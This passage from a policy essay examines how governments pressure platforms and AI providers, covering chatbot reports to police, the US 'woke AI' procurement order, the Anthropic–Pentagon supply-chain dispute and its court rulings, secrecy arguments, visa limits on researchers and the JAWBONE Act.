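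A threshold that requires a specific threat to another person therefore seems better than one based on violent language alone, even though it will miss some attackers. Outsiders could judge the threshold better if companies published how many of their reports the police closed without finding a danger. Users reported to the police also have less protection than users a company bans, who can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those decisions after 398,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2026). A user whom the police clear may never learn that a company reported them.

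### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

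The White House budget office issued guidance that December telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. At a minimum, suppliers must provide their acceptable-use policy, a document on the model's training, risks and limits, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the standing instructions a supplier gives its model and for bias test results. Under the order, agencies are to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking its terms may have to pay for the model's removal.

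A buyer may reasonably insist on accurate answers. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, which would be a serious fault in a tool for officials. Requiring disclosure is also milder than requiring models to pass tests of what they must refuse, as China does.

But the neutrality principle isn't neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and the order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", concepts that researchers study and dispute. A supplier unsure whether an answer on these subjects is acceptable has a commercial reason to favour the administration's view. Disclosing documents to an agency does little to correct this unless the public can read them too.

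The order does not regulate the private market, so any effect on the public depends on whether suppliers keep separate versions for the government. They sometimes do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and records that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the CDC until Anthropic arranged a fix. A company can loosen refusals for one customer, but it has less reason to train a second model with different political answers if one version will satisfy everybody.

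Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this has happened. Researchers could ask the public versions of several models the same political questions before and after their makers signed federal contracts, and compare the answers with those from models whose makers did not sign. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. That should protect a company from an open demand to change its public chatbot, but it does little for users if the company quietly makes the change to please a government customer.

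### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the American government tried to remove a limit that Anthropic had placed on government use of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use.

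In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the two restrictions.

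Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The department argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, decide how to use the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the department's risk memo, noted that the company shapes each new version of Claude. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president. This made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's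 position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates this uncertainty.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

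### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and misused the first of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he had written to the company about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

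On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Training a model to refuse some tasks could therefore count as manipulating it, whatever the motive. On the point about installed models, the majority replied that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI.

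The laws differ, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Timing cannot settle that question, because Anthropic refused the term and published its reasons on the same day. The scope of the measures is better evidence. A department that only wanted dependable software would have reason to remove Claude from its own systems, but not to forbid contractors from using it in work unrelated to the military, which looks much more like punishment.

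Both decisions stand for now, so the Department of Defense may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it.

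### Who should set the limit

Hegseth is right that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives. A company can also change its mind, and its refusal protects nobody if a competitor accepts the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. But a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, so its objection is a useful warning.

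Putting the objection in a contract makes it an obligation, but a weak one. The Americans protected by the limit on surveillance are not parties to the contract, may never see it, and probably cannot enforce it. Anthropic also had no way to detect a breach.

Only a legislature can bind every agency and every supplier through a public rule that courts enforce. Congress has not decided how far officials may use AI to watch Americans, so allowing "all lawful uses" does not amount to deferring to the legislature. Much of the existing law dates from a time when nobody could read everything the government was allowed to collect. Agencies can now buy software that analyses billions of public posts, as the monitoring of visa holders shows. If Congress has not considered a use, its lawfulness does not show that voters' representatives approved it.

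Until Congress decides, the fairest arrangement is the ordinary commercial one, in which a company may refuse to sell its product for a certain use and the government may buy elsewhere. The appeals court's reading of the law puts this at risk. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Such a supplier is unlikely to warn anyone about what its model should not do.

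## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic could sue the Department of Defense because it knew which official had acted against it, and when. Few people affected by the other arrangements had that information.

| Case | Lever | What AI did | Legal basis | What was public | Who could contest | How facts came out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monitoring of visa holders | Reading posts, then arrest or visa revocation | No proven role in the known arrests; agencies bought monitoring tools | Immigration statutes | The threat to watch everyone, not the criteria | Those arrested; associations | Trial, purchasing records, press | Policy ruled unconstitutional; protection for two associations' members |
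| British unit | Referrals | Followed stories; newer tool finds posts for analysts | No dedicated statute | Existence and some rules, no totals | Almost nobody, without notice | Information requests, inquiry, US subpoena | Continues |
| Israeli Cyber Unit | Referrals | Unclear | Government's residual power | Some totals, not the posts | Authors, but they get no notice | Official figures, leaks | Court rejected challenge |
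| Biden officials and platforms | Referrals, alleged threats | Platforms' own moderation only | None for threats | Public statements, not private messages | Users who could trace a removal | Court-ordered disclosure | No standing; narrow settlement |
| ICE group and Eyes Up app | Informal pressure | None shown | None for threats | Officials' boasts | The group's and app's owners | Officials' own statements | Preliminary injunction, then a permanent one by agreement; no duty to restore |
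| India's Sahyog portal | Removal orders | May speed up removals | Section 79(3)(b), disputed | Rules, hardly any totals | Platforms; authors who find out | Court hearings, information request | Upheld; appeals on hold |
| EU Digital Services Act | Removal orders, trusted flaggers, risk duties | Made 43% of recorded decisions | The Act | Rules and a flawed database, not private meetings | Users and platforms | Audits, US subpoenas | In force |
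| EU message scanning | Permitted detection | Looks for new images and grooming | Temporary regulation | Rules and patchy figures | Users who find out | Company and Commission reports | Voluntary until April 2028 |
| China | Detection duties, chatbot rules | Filters posts, shapes answers | Published laws | Laws, not directives | Users, mainly by complaining to platforms | Leaks, researchers' tests | Continues with higher fines |
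| Chatbot records | Legal demands, companies' reports to police | Flags conversations | Warrants, subpoenas, company policy | Totals, few details | Users, usually afterwards | Court files, company reports | Numbers rising |
| US conditions on AI suppliers | Government contracts | Produces the answers at issue | Purchasing and supply-chain laws | The order on "woke AI"; some contract terms | Suppliers | Lawsuits, company statements | Courts divided over Anthropic |

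American courts ruled at least partly for the scholars, for Kassandra Rosado and for Anthropic. In all three cases, officials had spoken publicly about what they were doing. Adalah and the *Murthy* plaintiffs lost mainly because they could not connect an official to a particular removal. Their side may have suffered just as much, since readers lose access to a post whether it is removed after a private email or an attorney general celebrates its removal on television.

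For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to how common hidden arrangements are. It includes only cases that somebody has discovered, so it overrepresents officials who boast and governments that have to publish, and it omits informal arrangements that have stayed secret.

A published legal basis is of limited help to users on its own. India, China and the EU all publish their rules, but only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles most authors to a reason and an outside review when their content is restricted. These rights do not cover what officials tell platforms in meetings.

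### What each side gains and loses

Officials mostly gain access to posts and conversations without legal process. A British official can have a platform review a lawful post without asking a court. American police normally need a warrant for chatbot conversations, but not if the company decides to report them. In India and China, where statutes already let officials demand removals, officials gain labour, because the platform pays for the reading and deleting. Users who never hear of the demand also blame the platform.

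Private campaigners whom officials listen to also benefit. Canary Mission supplied most of the names in the student cases. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that Rosado's Facebook group came to Pam Bondi's and Kristi Noem's attention after the activist Laura Loomer publicly flagged it to them. Neither Canary Mission nor Loomer had to explain their actions to the people they singled out.

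A platform that cooperates may get protection from liability, a contract or goodwill. In return, it loses some of its freedom to refuse later requests, because a company that grants 94% of requests will have to explain why it turned one down. Governments can also come to depend on companies. American defence agencies had used Claude for about two years when their dispute with Anthropic began. That gave the company some bargaining power, but not enough to keep them as customers.

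Users lose posts, privacy and occasionally their liberty. A citizen with a large following and a lawyer is much safer than a foreign student or someone who writes in a language that classifiers handle badly. Some users also benefit. A strict deadline helps a woman whose intimate pictures are removed within two hours, and a matched image helps a child when it leads police to them.

Deleting a post also harms the people who would have read it. Unlike the author, they do not know it existed, so they never complain and are easy to forget. All chatbot users are in the same position when an answer leaves information out. Telling authors about removals is therefore only a partial remedy, even when platforms do it properly.

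### Do platforms check the state?

On a more hopeful view, large companies and governments restrain each other, and their rivalry gives users some protection. X's lawsuit in India supports this view, while Apple's and Meta's behaviour in the United States counts against it.

Apple and Meta had a much stronger legal position than X, because the First Amendment protects them from official threats over what they carry. X was a foreign company in a country whose courts later held that it could not claim freedom of speech, as Supreme Today's *Content Regulation and Intermediary Liability* reports. X still sued, while Apple and Meta removed what Bondi wanted removed. Rosado and the owner of Eyes Up brought the American lawsuit. Goldman, a law professor who harshly criticizes the administration, is nearly as critical of the two companies, which he says showed "zero backbone".

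X sued, but it complied with more than nine in ten Indian requests while the case was going on. The lawsuit also served X's own interests, since a platform that ignores a section 79 notice risks prosecution. According to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026), X told the appeal court that authorities across India were using the portal to avoid the statutory blocking process. Indian users would benefit if X won that argument, but they have no control over when X makes it.

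The comparison is limited because it involves three companies, two legal systems and very different demands. Apple and Meta were also dealing with their home government, which can hurt them in many more ways than India can hurt X. Still, Anthropic's conduct fits the same explanation. It gave up most of its restrictions when the Pentagon asked and went to court after the government attacked its whole business. X had little to lose by refusing the British unit's claims about its posts, and apparently rejected most of them. Companies seem to resist when a demand threatens them directly or when they risk little by resisting, and a user whose post has no value to the company can't rely on either being true.

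The theory also assumes that the state needs the platform. Officials who only read public posts do not.

### What would remain without AI

Most of the coercion in the table does not depend on AI. Bondi needed only a message to Apple and a television appearance. Analysts found Rümeysa Öztürk through a website, British and Israeli officials could still send referrals without AI, and China was making online services censor posts long before language models existed.

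The activities that would shrink are those that involve examining everyone. Nobody could continuously vet 55 million visa holders by hand or look for grooming in every conversation on a messaging service. (Matching known images would continue.)

AI is needed more for finding material than for deciding what to do with it. Software alone makes about nine million of the 21 million moderation decisions that platforms report in the EU each day. If a person needed 30 seconds for each one, about 9,400 people working eight-hour days could make all nine million. That would be expensive but possible for companies this large. But somebody would first have to find those nine million items among everything else that people had posted or put up for sale.

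A few of the harms exist only because of AI, such as state-approved chatbot answers and stored records of what people have confided to chatbots. But a law that regulated only the government's use of AI would not affect Bondi's phone calls or most of the referrals.

### The case for secrecy, and how far it goes

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help an opponent learn to evade detection. A foreign intelligence service with a thousand fake accounts can post a slightly different version of a story from each one and see which versions disappear. If it also knows the officials' search terms, the number of analysts and which removals began with a referral, it can find gaps in the monitoring much faster. A figure that looks harmless alone may help once the service combines it with others. The argument is plausible, and British officials have relied on versions of it.

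The argument for publicity concerns a different audience, ordinary people, who cannot follow, criticise or vote against a rule they do not know about. Nor can anyone correct a mistake they cannot see. A government that hides a rule from a hostile state usually hides it from its own citizens as well, but it can often avoid this because disclosure can be partial.

A government can start by admitting that an arrangement exists. There is almost no reason to keep that secret, since Russia can already guess that British officials monitor Russian propaganda.

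A government can also publish the rules its officials must follow. It would have good reason to withhold the signals that expose a fake account, but not the legal standard, the topics officials may search for or the kinds of post they may report. A propagandist who learned that officials may not report criticism of ministers might disguise his work as such criticism, but he would probably have thought of that without seeing the rules.

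An opponent can learn something about capacity from total numbers, so a weekly count for each platform might help them, but an annual figure published some months late would help very little. Rounding can also protect sensitive totals, but it can remove nearly all the information, as Anthropic's range of 0 to 99 national security demands shows.

The case for secrecy is strongest when the question is whether to notify the person affected. If a platform tells the operator of a fake account that an official reported it, the operator knows to abandon that account and perhaps related ones. A suspect who is notified may destroy evidence. Neither reason applies to a British resident who argued against vaccine passports. An official who cannot yet tell whether someone is a resident or a Russian agent could delay the notice, but the delay should have a time limit, because an indefinite delay amounts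 to a refusal.

A confidential audit gives an independent person full access without revealing anything to hostile actors, so fear of those actors is no argument against it as long as the auditor can keep a secret. But audit is a weak substitute for the other kinds of disclosure, because the public has to take the auditor's word.

The British government accepts the first degree and part of the second. It refuses to tell Parliament even what share of referrals platforms uphold, and the argument about hostile actors does not justify that refusal.

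### How hidden arrangements became known

Lawsuits have produced the most reliable evidence, because a judge can order officials to hand over documents and lawyers can question them under oath. But somebody has to know enough to sue, and a settlement can end the search for evidence, as it did in *Murthy*.

Information requests cost little to file and don't require the requester to show an injury, and one produced the only count of Sahyog's traffic. Their weakness is that the agency under suspicion is the first to decide whether to release the information. British departments, for example, refused most of Big Brother Watch's requests about the disinformation unit.

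Leaks disclose information that governments and companies refuse to release, but often without the facts needed to interpret it. The leaked Chinese dataset has no known creator, and it is unclear whether anyone used it on live posts. Meta's leaked figures show how fast it removed posts at Israel's request, but not whether a person reviewed them first.

Foreign legislatures have been surprisingly effective at exposing government contacts with platforms. British MPs could not find out how much content the disinformation unit flagged, but the country learned of the Southport emails from Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee in Washington. The committee could subpoena TikTok and had no reason to spare British officials embarrassment. It also chose what to publish, and it had its own argument to support. 9to5Mac reports that the committee has also opened an investigation into the Justice Department's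 pressure on Apple and Google, but the messages to the companies have not yet been made public.

Researchers can test what a system does without anyone's permission. They have measured what Chinese chatbots refuse to answer and found implausible entries in the DSA database. But they can seldom show who gave an order, and politicians can make their work very difficult. Jordan's committee also investigated the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the observatory lost its funding and its leaders under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down.

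### Visa limits for people who study platforms

That case concerns a more direct threat to researchers. In May 2025 Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor Americans. The internal memorandum behind the announcement also covered anyone "complicit in" censorship, along with their immediate families. In December, according to press reports, consular officers received a cable with instructions to search the work histories and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B visa applicants for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse. Officers were to pursue a finding that anyone who had done such work was ineligible.

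On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, barred for his letter to Elon Musk. Another was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, the ratings organisation at issue in the *Daily Wire* lawsuit. Two led HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. The fifth, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, already lived in the United States with a green card, and Rubio had declared him deportable under the law he used against Mahmoud Khalil.

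The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) has about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. It sued in March 2026, and on 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy.

The government said it was acting only against people who help foreign governments censor Americans. Boasberg accepted that this is a legitimate aim when a foreign official threatens an American platform with fines or arrests, and he said Breton's was "at most a closer case". But the government could not connect the other four to any use of a foreign state's power. It had punished them for things like publishing reports, rating websites and lobbying advertisers. Boasberg concluded that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because a foreigner who called for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. He also noted a press report that the State Department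 had looked for European governments abusing the DSA to censor online content and had found "no evidence" of it.

Boasberg's decision on standing may matter more to other plaintiffs. The government argued that the fear among CITR's members was self-inflicted, a kind of injury the Supreme Court refused to accept in *Murthy*. Boasberg looked at the effects on CITR itself. Members had asked it to take their names off its website, stopped signing in at events and refused to put their names to its report. CITR had also spent tens of thousands of dollars splitting its annual summit in two so that nobody had to cross the American border. He found the fear reasonable because the department had already punished the leaders of two member organisations and warned others to "reverse course".

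The unions challenging the monitoring of visa holders face the same objection. The government's *Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that they lack standing both through their members and in their own right. The unions too can describe meetings that people no longer attend, but Boasberg's ruling does not bind another judge. CITR could also point to an unusually clear threat, because the government had named its targets and offered to add more.

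The remedy is broader than the one in *AAUP v. Rubio*. Boasberg suspended the policy itself, which also benefits people outside CITR, whereas Judge William Young protected only members of the two associations. Boasberg's ruling is still preliminary and does not decide anyone's visa, and he denied CITR a separate order against retaliation. The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by the coalition's lawyers, shows that the two sides were still arguing over what the stay of the policy means after Boasberg partly granted a request to clarify it.

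The government acknowledges the December cable but has never released it. Visa applicants had to learn from journalists which jobs might disqualify them, and it is hard to see how a hostile state could have exploited that list. The policy may also have influenced platforms from within, because a company that employs foreign engineers had a reason to keep them away from moderation, including the compliance work that European law requires.

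### Safeguards, tested against the cases

The JAWBONE Act (*Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act*, 2026) contains the most detailed safeguards before the US Congress. Roll Call notes that Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Rand Paul had tried before, but that this attempt is bipartisan. The bill's supporters range from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

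The bill would make agencies log officials' messages to platforms, broadcasters and AI providers about what appears on their services, even if the messages contain no threat. Agencies would send new entries to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise each message and identify any request in it, even an implied one. Referrals like the British ones would therefore appear in the log, and so would requests to change a platform's rules, which the DSA database leaves out.

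The log would be slow. Facebook disabled Rosado's group on 14 October 2025, and an official's message from that day could have stayed out of the portal until 11 February 2026, the day she sued. She didn't need a log to learn of the government's role, because Bondi had already taken credit. Someone whom an official had reported quietly would still find the information useful four months late.

The exclusions are more worrying than the delay. The log would leave out classified information, messages about child abuse material and actions that are part of a lawful investigation. An official who wanted an ICE-tracking app removed could say he was investigating threats to agents. To guard against this, the bill would have each agency's inspector general check at least every two years whether officials are leaving out messages they should have logged. The bill also covers pressure on companies that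 make chatbots, as AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* explains, but it exempts instructions about an agency's own use of an AI system. That exemption would probably cover most of the conditions in the order on "woke AI".

The bill doesn't require anyone to tell a post's author that a public authority reported it. She would have to think of searching the website, and the summary there might not identify her post. The DSA and India's December advisory are better in this respect. A one-line notice to authors could have given Adalah and Big Brother Watch the identifiable victims they lacked. It would have helped the *Murthy* plaintiffs less, because once a platform changes its rules, nobody needs to report individual posts.

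Those plaintiffs had trouble with standing for two reasons, and the bill addresses the first better than the second. First, they asked for an order about future conduct after the pressure had eased. The Senate Commerce Committee complains that courts dismiss such cases when officials leave office. A claim for damages concerns past conduct, so it would survive a change of government. Second, the plaintiffs had to trace a removal to an official. If the government contested standing, the bill would let a judge allow 30 days to gather evidence, with one extension of up to 30 more, but extra evidence was not enough to give the *Murthy* plaintiffs standing. The bill would also make attempted coercion unlawful even if the platform ignored it. Congress can do that, but it cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury.

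A less noticed provision of the bill, which would let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents, might help more. If pressure on a platform raised removals by a fifth, a state could try to prove with statistics that its residents as a group had lost posts, although no resident could prove that hers was among them. No court has tested this argument under the bill, and Missouri and Louisiana failed in *Murthy* on different evidence.

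Independent inspectors suit the arrangements in which giving notice would be most dangerous. They could check things that outsiders cannot, such as how many of a classifier's flags were right or whether a platform's reviewers defer to official referrals. Britain could give this job to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without publishing any search terms. The American inspectors general are less independent because a president can dismiss them. The bill partly makes up for this by showing the full log to the senior Republican and senior Democrat on two congressional committees at least once a year.

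Courts can also supervise secret demands for data. Section 702 lets U.S. agencies collect foreigners' messages with help from communications companies. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would give the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court oversight of some demands for technical help under that section. The bill also provides for reports to Congress on sensitive searches. If agencies make such demands of chatbot providers, a judge would see demands that the public now sees, at best, only as a range of numbers.

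None of these measures would have protected Öztürk, because officials could read her article without contacting a platform. There would have been no message to log and no removal to report to her. She needed a limit on what officials may do to people for lawful speech. Congress has already set one for deportations on foreign-policy grounds, although the secretary of state can override it by making a personal determination. Congress could extend that limit to visa revocations and require a judge to approve the exceptions.
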